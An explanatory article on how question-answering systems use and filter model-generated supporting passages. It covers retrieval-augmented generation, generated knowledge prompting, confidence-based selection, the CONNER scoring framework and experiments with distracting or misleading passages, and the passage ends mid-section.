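# Checking model-generated supporting text before it is used to answer questions

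## How generated text enters question answering

Question answering is the task of giving a short, correct answer to a question in ordinary language. In open-domain question answering, the question comes without a document that contains the answer. A system can search a large collection such as Wikipedia, or it can rely on parametric knowledge, which is the information a language model can produce from its trained weights (its parameters) alone. Many systems combine the two by giving the model supporting text along with the question. Early systems used text written by people, but now a language model may write some or all of it. Generated text can miss the point of the question, contain errors, or contradict more reliable evidence supplied with it.

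### Three arrangements

In the basic design, a retriever searches the collection for passages, and a reader uses them to answer the question. In *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) built such a system over more than five million articles. Their retriever matched words and word pairs and returned five articles per question. Their reader, a neural network, then marked the stretch of text most likely to be the answer. Across four test sets, the five articles contained the answer for between 70 and 86 per cent of questions, so the reader could not mark a correct answer for the rest.

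Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, used a model that composes its answer word by word, and gave the design its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Their "generator" is the component that writes the answer, which can confuse anyone who comes to later work. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) calls that component the reader and keeps "generator" for a model that writes supporting text. For a question *q* and a collection *C*, it distinguishes three arrangements:

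- Retrieve then read: answer = reader(*q*, retriever(*q*, *C*)).
- Generate then read: answer = reader(*q*, generator(*q*)).
- Both together: answer = reader(*q*, retriever(*q*, *C*), generator(*q*)).

In generate-then-read, a passage depends only on the question and the generator's weights, not on a document collection, so it has no source document. A retrieved passage does have one, though on the open web a model may have written that document. The same model can both generate the passage and read it. In GenRead, the method from *Generate Rather Than Retrieve* (Yu, Iter and colleagues, 2022), one prompt asks the model for a background document and the next supplies that document along with the question.

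### Benchmarks and exact match

Research in this area often uses two question sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and both were still in use in 2026. Natural Questions (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) consists of real Google search queries, with answers that annotators marked on Wikipedia pages. TriviaQA (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains about 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts, with evidence documents that the researchers gathered afterwards.

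The usual score is exact match (EM), the percentage of answers identical to an accepted answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. EM is easy to compute and strict. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) had people re-mark answers to 301 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, scored 12.6 by EM and 71.4 by human judgement. Some of the answers that EM rejected were correct names missing from the accepted list, such as "Jicheng" for the former name of Beijing, where the list had "Peking". Others were whole sentences containing the right year. Some researchers therefore count an answer as correct if it contains an accepted one.

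Strict exact-match (EM) scoring also distorts comparisons. When Kamalloo and colleagues put 64 example questions and answers in the prompt, InstructGPT's EM score rose by 21 points, to 33.9, while its score from human judges rose by only 4.4. Most of the EM gain probably came from answers in a format that EM accepts. Supporting text can also change the format of an answer, so a small EM gain from an added passage is weak evidence that the passage supplied knowledge.

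### Why generate a passage at all

One reason to use generated text is that a small or specialised collection may hold nothing on the question. Retrieval systems also commonly cut documents into pieces of about 100 words, which can separate an answer from the sentence needed to understand it. A generator instead produces text for the specific question. Yu and colleagues found that generated passages contained the correct answer more often than the top retrieved ones.

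The less obvious reason is that models hold facts they fail to produce when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original text up to the missing answer and let it continue, or asked the question directly after that text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 passed for 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Yet without surrounding text or room for intermediate reasoning, they failed to reliably answer questions about 25 to 33 per cent of the facts. *Inside-Out* (2025) found a more extreme gap. For 7.2 per cent of questions on average, a model ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate but was extremely unlikely to generate it.

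A model can close part of that gap by writing related material first. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the tenth king of Nepal, and without reasoning it gave a wrong name. They then took the facts from one of the model's reasoning traces (the text it writes before answering), removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as supporting text. This time the model named the right king. When they replaced the facts with meaningless filler of similar length, it named the seventh king.

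Filler alone can also improve accuracy. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 hard factual questions, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning with the repeated sentence "Let me think." Accuracy was 26.2 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent with reasoning switched off. Real facts improved accuracy more than filler did, so content matters, but without a filler control, researchers cannot tell how much of a gain is due to the content.

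The benefit of generating whole passages depends on the questions. Yu and colleagues found that InstructGPT's exact match score on Natural Questions was 20.9 when it answered directly and 28.0 when it first read a passage it had generated. With passages from a Google search instead, it scored 28.8. On TriviaQA, its own passages raised its score only from 57.5 to 59.0.

### Why a generated passage is risky

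The process that recalls a stored fact can just as easily produce a false one, in equally confident prose. Asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, InstructGPT wrote a detailed account of Jack Nicholson's win, which came in 1976. Fluent prose can also lead a checker to accept a wrong answer. Kamalloo and colleagues found 47 wrong answers from InstructGPT that contained material no source supported. As a judge, InstructGPT accepted 30 of them, and the stronger GPT-4 accepted nine.

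False intermediate text carries over into answers. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check each factual claim in the reasoning traces. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 per cent of final answers were correct when all the claims were correct, compared with 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, a set of simpler questions built from templates, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. These gaps overstate the effect of false claims, because hard questions make both false claims and wrong answers more likely. Comparing traces for the same question gave a smaller difference in the same direction.

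Combining retrieved and generated passages does not remove the risk. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* reports questions that a reader answered correctly from retrieved passages alone but got wrong when generated passages were added, even though the right evidence was still there.

### Four passages for one question

Take an invented question about an invented place: in what year did the lighthouse at Port Ellery get its first electric lamp? The correct answer is 1931. Suppose the retriever returns these two passages:

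- "Keepers at Port Ellery burned oil until 1931, when they fitted the lighthouse's first electric lamp."
- "Masons finished the harbour wall at Port Ellery in 1908."

The generator adds two more:

- "A diesel engine in the keeper's cottage powered the first electric lamp at the Port Ellery lighthouse." (In fact the current came by cable from the town.)
- "The Port Ellery lighthouse received its first electric lamp in the autumn of 1924."

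| Passage | Relevance | Factuality | Conflict with another passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric lamp in 1931 | high | true | yes, with 1924 |
| Harbour wall in 1908 | low | true | no |
| Diesel engine | high | false | no |
| Electric lamp in 1924 | high | false | yes, with 1931 |

Relevance is how closely a passage bears on the question, whether or not the passage is true. The diesel passage is relevant in this sense because it is about the right lamp. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. In *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025), a relevant passage must contain at least part of the correct answer, so only the 1931 passage would qualify.

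Factuality is whether the content is true, or whether someone can verify it from outside evidence. A strict fact-checker would discard the diesel passage even when the question is about the year, which the error doesn't affect. The same error would lead to a wrong answer if the question were about the power supply.

The harbour-wall passage is true but can still mislead, because it gives a year next to the name Port Ellery. Both it and the 1924 passage are distractors, passages that do not help to answer the question but can pull the reader towards a wrong answer. Amiraz and colleagues measure this pull by telling a reader to give no response if a passage lacks the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the reader responds anyway. Among passages without the answer, those that a retriever ranked highest distracted most. Re-ranking the results with a second model made the top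 ones more distracting, presumably because a passage ranked highly by both models looks very much like an answer.

Conflict requires two pieces of knowledge, so a passage cannot be in conflict by itself. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes conflict between passages, conflict between a passage and the model's parametric knowledge, and conflict within parametric knowledge, which appears when a model gives different answers to different wordings of the same question. If the 1931 passage were removed, the 1924 passage would still be false, but nothing on the page would contradict it. A correct passage can also conflict with the model's parametric knowledge if the world has changed since the model was trained.

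### Where a check can stand

A system can check before it generates anything, after generation, across sources, inside the reader, or after the answer.

Before generation, the question is whether the reader needs extra text at all. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, put the condition for retrieval as an inequality:

P(retrieval) × P(reading) > P(memory)

Retrieval improves accuracy only when P(retrieval) × P(reading) > P(memory). P(retrieval) is the chance that the search returns correct, relevant passages, P(reading) the chance that the reader answers correctly from them, and P(memory) the chance that it answers correctly from parametric knowledge. If the first two are 0.8 and 0.75, retrieval helps only where memory succeeds less than 60 per cent of the time. The same reasoning applies to generated passages, with P(retrieval) replaced by the chance that the generator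 writes a correct passage. The inequality is slightly too pessimistic because it assumes that a reader with bad passages always fails. The system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8 per cent of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

Extra text can lower accuracy. With a 72-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found that retrieving text for every question raised EM on Natural Questions from 27.4 to 37.6 but lowered it on WebQuestions, another set of search queries, from 25.4 to 22.9. Asking a model whether it needs retrieval is a poor test, since a 7-billion-parameter model requested it for about one question in a thousand, though retrieval raised its average score by 13 points. Chen and colleagues instead check the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of a draft answer and skip retrieval when those are high. Self-RAG,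 which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, trains the model to decide when to retrieve and to criticize its own output.

After generation, a filter can score supporting text and drop, shorten or reorder it before it reaches the reader. A relevance filter would remove the harbour wall and keep 1924, while a factuality filter would need outside evidence to remove 1924 and keep the harbour wall. Generated knowledge prompting relies instead on how confident each generated statement makes the reader. Gekhman and colleagues simulated a factuality filter on reasoning traces. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 27.9 per cent with no selection, 30.2 when they kept only traces that recalled facts, and 31.3 when those facts also had to be correct, so most of the gain came from keeping traces that recalled facts, correct or not. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment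 in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes a harder test, with snippets that a model wrote to look authoritative and give a wrong answer.

Cross-source checks compare passages with each other. *ReCon* (2026) describes one approach that trains the reader to abstain when passages offer different answers, and another, MADAM-RAG, that assigns each document to a separate model and has the models debate. Either could detect a conflict between a passage that gives 1931 and one that gives 1924. Choosing between the dates requires some other basis, and counting the passages that support each is a bad one. Yu and colleagues found that repeated generations for one question tend to duplicate each other, so the same error can appear in several passages.

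A check inside the reader keeps the passages but reduces their influence. *ReFilter* (2026) weights individual tokens (words or pieces of words), giving less weight to those that seem unhelpful. One of its tests replaced a third, and then two thirds, of the retrieved text with irrelevant medical articles from Wikipedia. Success on that test is little evidence that the method would catch the 1924 passage, whose wording fits the question.

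A system can also search for evidence about the reader model's answer after it is produced, then revise the answer. *ReCon* describes RARR as working this way. If the answer were 1924, the search might find the 1931 passage and the system could correct the answer. But a search that found a false page could also turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

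## Generated knowledge prompting: selection by the reader's confidence

*Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021; published at a conference in 2022) introduced a method that filters generated text by the reader's confidence, without outside evidence. One language model writes short statements about a question. A second model, the reader, answers the question using each statement in turn, and the method selects the answer in which the reader is most confident.

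### Writing the statements

The generator was GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. Its prompt contained a one-line instruction, five handwritten demonstrations and the new question. Each demonstration paired a question with a statement that makes the answer easy to work out. One question was "penguins have ... wings", with the number missing, and its statement was "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird." Liu and colleagues advise against using "Penguins have two wings" as the statement, because it gives the answer directly.

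GPT-3's output was partly random, so repeated runs produced different statements. The researchers usually took 20 per question, each at most 64 tokens long, and discarded blanks and repeats. Each set of five demonstrations suits one type of question, so a new task needs a new set. The method also fails on questions about events after the generator's training.

### The selection rule

Call the question *q* and the statements *k*₁ to *k*_M. The reader answers *q* alone (written *q*₀), and then answers again with each statement placed in front of the question (*q*₁ to *q*_M). Each time, it assigns a probability to every answer choice *a*. To get this probability, the researchers add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in the choice, then rescale so that the probabilities of all the choices sum to one. The score of a choice is its best result across all the readings:

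score(*a*) = max over *m* = 0, 1, …, M of p(*a* | *q*_m)

The choice with the highest score is the answer.

Taking this maximum already filters the statements, since the answer comes from a single reading and the other statements have no effect on it. Because *m* starts at zero, the system can also ignore every statement and keep the answer that the reader gave without help. The filter takes a lot of computation, though, since the reader must process every statement before the system can drop any. With 20 statements, the reader does 21 readings, including the one without a statement. The method also needs a fixed list of choices to compare.

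In one example from the paper, the question is what sponges mainly eat. Without a generated statement, the reader gave "cartilage" a probability of 0.95. With the statement "Sponges eat bacteria and other tiny organisms", it gave the correct choice, "krill and plankton", 0.99. If the statement had raised the correct choice only to 0.90, the rule would have selected "cartilage". In another example, about the number of legs on an easel, the reader gave "two" and "three" 0.45 each without a statement. A statement that raised "three" to 0.46 was enough to decide the answer, because the rule has no minimum margin.

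### Results and controls

Liu and colleagues used T5, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, as the main reader, without training it on the tasks. Its accuracy rose from 64.05 to 72.47 per cent on NumerSense, a set of sentences that are each missing a number word, and from 44.89 to 55.00 per cent on QASC, a set of eight-choice questions on school science.

The researchers also tried replacing the statements with other text. These results are from the development sets, which are separate from the test sets used for the figures above. CommonsenseQA has five-choice questions about everyday situations.

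| Text in front of the question | NumerSense | CommonsenseQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 39.89 | 48.16 |
| Random sentences from GPT-3 | 68.5 | 21.79 | 49.35 |
| GPT-3's continuations of the question | 70.5 | 42.51 | 55.83 |
| GPT-3's direct answers | 73.0 | 51.84 | 52.48 |
| Generated statements | 78.0 | 47.26 | 58.32 |

Random sentences cut accuracy on CommonsenseQA almost to the 20 per cent expected from guessing, but caused no such harm on the other two datasets. The set-up seems to imply that the reader's most confident answer was also selected when the sentences were random. If so, its unaided answer was always available, and it must have become more confident in wrong answers after reading irrelevant text.

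On QASC, letting GPT-3 continue the question produced about three quarters of the gain, so the demonstrations mattered less there than on NumerSense. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3's direct answers helped T5 more than its statements did. GPT-3 alone scored 71.58 on CommonsenseQA and 66.09 on QASC, well above T5 with GPT-3's statements. Some of the improvement on those two sets therefore probably came from giving a weaker model the output of a stronger one. The NumerSense results are better evidence for the method, because GPT-3 also gained 9.0 points there when given its own statements.

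Readers already trained on the task gained less. Generated knowledge raised the score of UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained on many question-answering sets, from 76.74 to 80.33 on QASC. On CommonsenseQA it raised the score from 85.18 to 85.34, while random sentences raised it to 85.42.

The quality of the generated statements limited the gains. On the QASC development set, T5 scored 58.32 with generated statements and 76.89 with the facts from which the questions had been constructed. Larger generators also produced larger gains. On NumerSense, the full GPT-3 added 10.5 points and a 6.7-billion-parameter version added 5.0, while versions with 1.3 billion parameters or fewer gave no significant gain.

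Accuracy on QASC rose with the number of statements, levelled off at 20 per question and then declined, which Liu and colleagues attributed to noisier statements. Selecting by maximum confidence would make this worse, since every extra statement is another chance for a persuasive falsehood to be selected. Suppose each statement independently has a 2 per cent chance of being false and more convincing than all the true ones. The chance of at least one such statement is then 33 per cent among 20 statements and 64 per cent among 50.

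### What people made of the selected statements

To see what the rule was selecting, two language-processing experts labelled up to 50 statements from each of NumerSense and QASC. Each statement had changed T5's answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and the experts did not know which. Their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

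They judged 83 per cent of the statements factual, 72 per cent helpful and 13 per cent harmful. A statement was harmful if it contradicted the right answer or supported a wrong one. Of the statements that corrected the reader, 93 per cent were helpful. Of those that misled it, 39 per cent were harmful, 21 per cent were helpful and the other 40 per cent were neutral. Of the harmful statements that misled the reader, 86 per cent were not factual.

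Liu and colleagues conclude that better factuality is a promising way to get more helpful statements. The benefit may be limited, because only about a third of the misleading statements in their figures were both harmful and false (0.39 × 0.86). A perfect fact-checker would remove that third, along with any false statements among the rest, but it would keep true statements that the reader misused. The percentages imply that fewer than 30 statements misled the reader, so the figure of 86 per cent is based on only about a dozen.

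The experts' labels also give a rough idea of how well confidence tracks truth. The statements the rule did not select were only slightly less factual and less helpful than those it selected.

### Maximum, sum and product

In the earlier example of the Port Ellery lighthouse, the reader must now choose between 1931, the correct answer, and 1924. The generator writes one true statement, one off-topic statement about the harbour wall, and one false statement that gives 1924. The probabilities are invented.

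| Reading | 1931 (right) | 1924 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| True statement | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Off-topic statement | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| False statement | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| **Maximum** | 0.80 | **0.90** |
| **Sum** | **2.05** | 1.95 |
| **Product** | 0.0264 | **0.0324** |

Taking the maximum gives 1924, although 1931 scores higher in three of the four readings. The product also gives 1924, because multiplying by 0.10 outweighs the support from the other readings. The sum narrowly gives 1931. It would also have given the wrong answer if the false statement had pushed the right answer below 0.05, or if the generator had written a second statement with the same error and effect. The second case is realistic because Yu and colleagues found that repeated generations tend to duplicate each other.

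Liu and colleagues compared the three rules on the QASC development set and found that the maximum did best, scoring 58.32 against 56.26 for the sum and 55.94 for the product. This is probably because few of the 20 statements bear on the answer. In a sum, the many unhelpful statements can outweigh the useful one, and in a product, a single bad reading can rule out the right choice. The maximum needs only one good statement, which is an advantage when good statements are rare and convincing false ones are even rarer. However, the comparison covers only one reader and one dataset, and the choice of rule mattered less than having the statements, since all three rules scored well above the 48.16 that T5 scored without them.

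### When confidence misleads

A model's confidence carries information about whether its answer is correct. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* measured how well the probability of a model's answer separated right answers from wrong ones. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal has an AUC of 0.5. On one part of a medical exam set, the AUC was 0.80 for GPT-4 and 0.84 for GPT-4o.

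False supporting text makes the reader's confidence a less reliable sign that its answer is correct. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, took 3,000 questions with supporting passages and had a model write plausible but misleading versions of the passages. Three open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, then answered each question 15 times with no passage, with the correct passage and with the misleading one. Correct passages raised accuracy and confidence, but misleading ones often made the models consistently wrong.

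The important cases are questions that a model mostly answered correctly on its own but mostly got wrong after reading the misleading passage. Uncertainty stayed low on these questions, and in two of the models it clearly fell, although a passage that contradicts what a model knows should make it less certain. One of the two, Qwen2.5-7B, answered "Joe Biden" when asked for the US president without a passage. After reading that an invented "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it gave his name instead, with higher scores than it had given Biden. Choosing the answer with the higher confidence would therefore select the invented president. Zhou and colleagues wrote their passages to mislead, so the results show how badly confidence can fail, but they don't measure how often an ordinary generator causes the failure.

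Asking a model to state its confidence as a number is no safer. In one experiment from *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), researchers replaced a small model's wrong answer with the right one, and the model's stated confidence dropped. It dropped almost as much when they substituted a different wrong answer. The model's confidence seems to have depended on whether the answer was the one it had given, and hardly at all on whether the answer was correct.

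A related bias could affect systems in which the same model writes the supporting text and reads it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports tests in which models rated their confidence in each of four mutually exclusive answers separately, so the ratings should have summed to 100 per cent. The average total was between roughly 135 and 243 per cent when the answers appeared to come from a user, and between 198 and 315 per cent when they appeared to be the model's own. The rescaling in generated knowledge prompting brings the total to 100 per cent, which removes the excess but cannot correct a wrong ranking. The tests concerned answers, and a model may treat its own background statements differently.

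Signals inside the model may predict whether an answer is right better than its output probabilities do. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training small classifiers on a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes for each token. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the average log-probability of the answer gave an AUC of 0.591 and the best classifier gave 0.794. On TriviaQA the gap was much smaller, 0.774 against 0.812. These tests did not use the misleading passages, so we don't know whether such a classifier would catch the errors those passages cause. The classifier also needs access to the hidden states, which companies don't usually give for commercial models.

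### Knowledge first in current models

T5 answered immediately, but many current models write a long reasoning trace first. For factual questions, that trace often contains the sort of statements that GPT-3 wrote for T5. Gekhman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the facts from its own traces, as in the question about the king of Nepal. This is close to generated knowledge prompting without the selection rule. Across their question sets, the facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, measured as the chance that at least one of many sampled answers is right.

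Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5 to 20 per cent of facts that it had apparently not stored. Reasoning helped most with rare facts. With Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for little-read Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for popular ones.

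A model that already reasons gains much less from an extra instruction to write things out. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that suppressing reasoning lowered scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions by an average of 6.9 points. Adding "think step-by-step" to normal reasoning raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. For GPT-5.2, the instruction raised the score on Natural Questions from 57.0 to 58.1 per cent.

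Training produced a larger improvement. Ma and Hewitt rewarded GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for correct answers to TriviaQA questions. Its score on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent, counting an answer as right if it contained an accepted one. Exact match rose by 27.1 points, but much of that larger gain probably came from changes in format. The traces became only slightly longer, so better recall did not require a fuller list of background facts. In many of the newly correct cases, the model reached the right answer sooner.

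Evidence from multiple-choice tests is less favourable to writing knowledge first. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 open models with and without step-by-step prompting. With it, scores on reasoning tasks rose in 14 models, while scores on knowledge tasks rose in nine and did not change significantly overall.

The closest recent test of the original idea is *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026), which compared eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice sets, using the same questions, models and answer extraction for each. One of them, Self-Generate, has a model write a context document and then answer from it. It lowered accuracy by 2.95 points compared with asking directly, and it was the only technique with a consistent effect whether or not the models had reasoning enabled. Five other techniques raised accuracy by 3.92 to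 4.69 points in models without reasoning, but made almost no difference with reasoning enabled.

This contradicts the gains from 2021 less directly than it seems to. Self-Generate uses a single document and can't fall back on the unaided answer, so it tests generation without a filter. Multiple-choice questions also leave less room to improve recall, because the right answer is already listed. Calderon and colleagues found that models could often pick the correct answer from the choices when they couldn't produce it themselves.

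The kind of generated text also matters. In the best technique tested by Preet and colleagues, the model wrote related example questions instead of a background document. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) found that paragraphs synthesised for each problem helped both ordinary and reasoning models, and that paragraphs on how to solve the problem generally helped more than paragraphs of facts. Reasoning models can therefore still use good supporting text, but a background document they write themselves mostly repeats work they already do before answering.

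## CONNER and the distractor tests: whether irrelevance or falsehood does more harm

A reader's confidence is a poor guide to whether a statement is true, so a system might do better to score the text itself, which means choosing which properties to score. In *Beyond Factuality*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) built a scoring framework called CONNER and concluded from it that relevance and coherence matter more than small factual errors. Their figures support only part of that conclusion, and later experiments found that a false statement does great harm when it answers the question directly.

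### What CONNER scores

CONNER gives a passage four scores for its own properties and two for its effect on the answer. To score factuality, it splits passage *k* into sentences *s*₁ to *s*_m and searches for evidence on each one. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text supports, contradicts or leaves open another, then compares every sentence *s*_i with every piece of evidence *e*_ij found for it:

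factuality(*k*) = min over *i* of max over *j* of NLI(*s*_i, *e*_ij)

The NLI model returns separate scores for supported, unverified and refuted. Each sentence gets the score of its best evidence, and the passage gets the score of its least supported sentence. Researchers who want a more tolerant measure can use the mean sentence score instead of the minimum.

A ranking model trained on labelled Bing searches scores the passage's relevance to the question. Coherence covers how fluent each sentence is and how well the sentences follow one another. Informativeness is high when a language model assigns the passage a low probability, so surprising falsehoods can score well, as can new facts. In an example from Chen and colleagues, giving "Chicago" as the capital of the United States counts as more informative than giving "Washington".

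Helpfulness compares the passage with random text. Let L(*k*) = −log P(*a* | *q*, *k*), which is small when the reader gives the right answer *a* a high probability after reading *k*. Then:

helpfulness(*k*) = max(0, 1 − L(*k*) / average L over random passages)

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.1 after random passages and 0.5 after passage *k*. The losses are 2.30 and 0.69, so helpfulness is 0.70. A passage no better than random text scores zero. Since random text can itself lower accuracy, a positive score does not prove the passage is better than no passage.

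The last score, validity, uses the NLI model to check whether the reader's answer agrees with the correct one, so it is less strict than exact match.

### Less factual passages, more valid answers

Chen and colleagues took 500 questions from Natural Questions and gave a LLaMA model passages from several sources. The retriever was DPR, which its developers had trained partly on the same question set. "ChatGPT" here means text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model. These are the results when the generators had no examples in their prompts:

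| Source of passages | Factually consistent (%) | Relevance | Answer validity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR (retrieved) | 97.78 | 0.75 | 36.86 |
| ChatGPT | 83.63 | 0.85 | 43.35 |
| LLaMA | 94.20 | 0.73 | 42.00 |
| FLAN-T5 | 58.40 | 0.68 | 32.47 |

ChatGPT's passages were 14 points less consistent with the evidence than the retrieved ones, but they led to more valid answers. This result is the main support for the view that relevance matters more than small errors.

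The comparison shows less than it appears to. The retrieved passages and most of the evidence used to check them came from Wikipedia, so the passages were almost certain to score near 100. The checker could not verify 13.6 per cent of ChatGPT's text and refuted only 2.77 per cent, so the experiment had few detected falsehoods from ChatGPT whose harm it could measure. The checker refuted 13.8 per cent of FLAN-T5's text, and that model produced the least valid answers.

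Relevance doesn't explain the whole ranking either. LLaMA's passages scored slightly lower than the retrieved ones for relevance, but validity was five points higher with them. LLaMA was also the reader, which may have helped.

### What predicts a valid answer

Passages from different sources differ in many ways at once, so comparing passages from the same source is more informative. Chen and colleagues did this with Somers' D, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association. The table shows how well each score predicted answer validity on Natural Questions.

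| Passages | Factuality | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Generated, all three models | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| ChatGPT only | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA only | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| FLAN-T5 only | 0.23 | −0.16 |

Relevance predicted validity for retrieved passages, while factuality hardly did. For generated passages, factuality was the better predictor, though a weak one, and the pooled correlation for relevance was −0.02. That figure combines a modest positive correlation for ChatGPT, for which factuality was still the better predictor, with a negative one for FLAN-T5. Paragraph coherence barely correlated with validity in either group (−0.06 for retrieved passages and −0.03 for generated ones), so these correlations don't support the part of the conclusion about coherence.

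The reversal probably occurs because a score can only predict an outcome if the score varies. Nearly every retrieved passage was true, so truth could not separate the useful passages from the useless ones. Generated passages are written for the specific question, so most are on topic and relevance separates them poorly. CONNER's relevance score also matched human ratings less closely for generated passages (0.37 to 0.55, again by Somers' D) than for retrieved ones (0.69), and this noise may further weaken its predictions.

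A relevance filter may therefore do little for generated text, because it would remove few passages, and those would not be much worse than the ones it kept. It could help a lot with retrieved passages. The correlations don't show which fault does more damage when it occurs, because they depend on how often each fault appeared in this sample.

### Errors in the decisive detail

The effect of an error depends on whether the answer relies on it. When asked who wrote the song "The Glory of Love", LLaMA produced a passage that named the right writer, Billy Hill, but got other details wrong. The reader model still answered correctly. FLAN-T5's passage named Irving Berlin, and the reader repeated the name. For another question, about precipitation with a high concentration of acids, DPR returned an accurate but irrelevant passage on ice pellets, and the reader wrongly answered "icy rain".

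CONNER's factuality score does not make this distinction. In a hypothetical passage of five sentences, four have a support of 0.95 and one has 0.10. The minimum is 0.10 and the mean is 0.78, whether the weak sentence names the writer or lists a later recording. To treat the two cases differently, a filter would have to identify the sentence the answer depends on and check it most strictly.

Longer passages have more room for errors of both kinds. Chen and colleagues found that LLaMA made more errors when it wrote at length or about topics whose Wikipedia pages had few readers. They recommend asking for concise text.

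The scores also leave out part of what makes a passage useful. Larger versions of LLaMA and FLAN-T5 did not reliably score higher on the four properties of the text, but their passages were more helpful and led to more valid answers.

### Choosing the best of five passages

Chen and colleagues tried using the scores to filter passages. ChatGPT wrote five passages per question, and the system kept the one with the highest weighted sum of factuality, relevance, paragraph coherence and informativeness. Helpfulness rose 43 per cent, from 0.1461 to 0.2090. Validity rose only from 43.45 to 44.28 per cent, which would be about four more questions in 500.

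The two results are compatible because helpfulness depends on the probability of the right answer, which can rise without changing the answer the reader chooses. If a better passage raises that probability from 0.20 to 0.35 while a wrong answer stays at 0.50, helpfulness improves but the reader still gets the question wrong. Helpfulness also improves when a passage raises the probability of a right answer the reader would have chosen anyway.

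A weighted sum does not show which of its parts contributed to the result. Removing the filters one at a time would show this, as in the ablation of Knowledge Card, which has separate filters for relevance, length and truth.

### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

To measure the harm of irrelevance by itself, researchers add irrelevant but otherwise harmless text and see what changes. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school arithmetic problems and added to each a sentence that did not affect the solution.

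In one problem, Maria buys an eight-dollar bar of soap every two months, so she spends 48 dollars a year. The test added a sentence about her neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. With one prompting method, the model used ten months as the interval for the soap and answered 960 dollars.

With step-by-step prompting, OpenAI's Codex solved 95 per cent of the original problems and 72.4 per cent of a sample of 4,000 altered ones. It solved every altered version of only 6 of the 100 original problems. Accuracy was 63.1 per cent when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7 per cent when it was on another topic. Problems were also harder when names in the added sentence overlapped with those in the original, while the size of the added number mattered less.

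Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy to 77.8 per cent. A majority vote over 20 attempts raised it to 88.1 per cent. The model could therefore often solve the altered problems, but not consistently.

Codex is long out of date, but Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that newer models were still sensitive to added text. They built a more controlled set of problems for *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* and found that training on strong distractors made the models more robust.

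### Related passages and random ones

In question answering, the equivalent comparison puts a passage that contains the answer next to one that doesn't. *The Power of Noise* (2024) reported that a single related passage without the answer could cut accuracy by a quarter. Its report that random passages could raise accuracy attracted more attention.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments in *The Powerless Noise*. With the original settings, Llama 2 answered 56.5 per cent of questions correctly when given only the right passage. Adding one related passage lowered this to 42.8 per cent, and adding one random passage lowered it to 48.8 per cent. With 14 random passages added, the score was 58.7 per cent, slightly higher than with the right passage alone. With 14 related passages added, it was 41.4 per cent.

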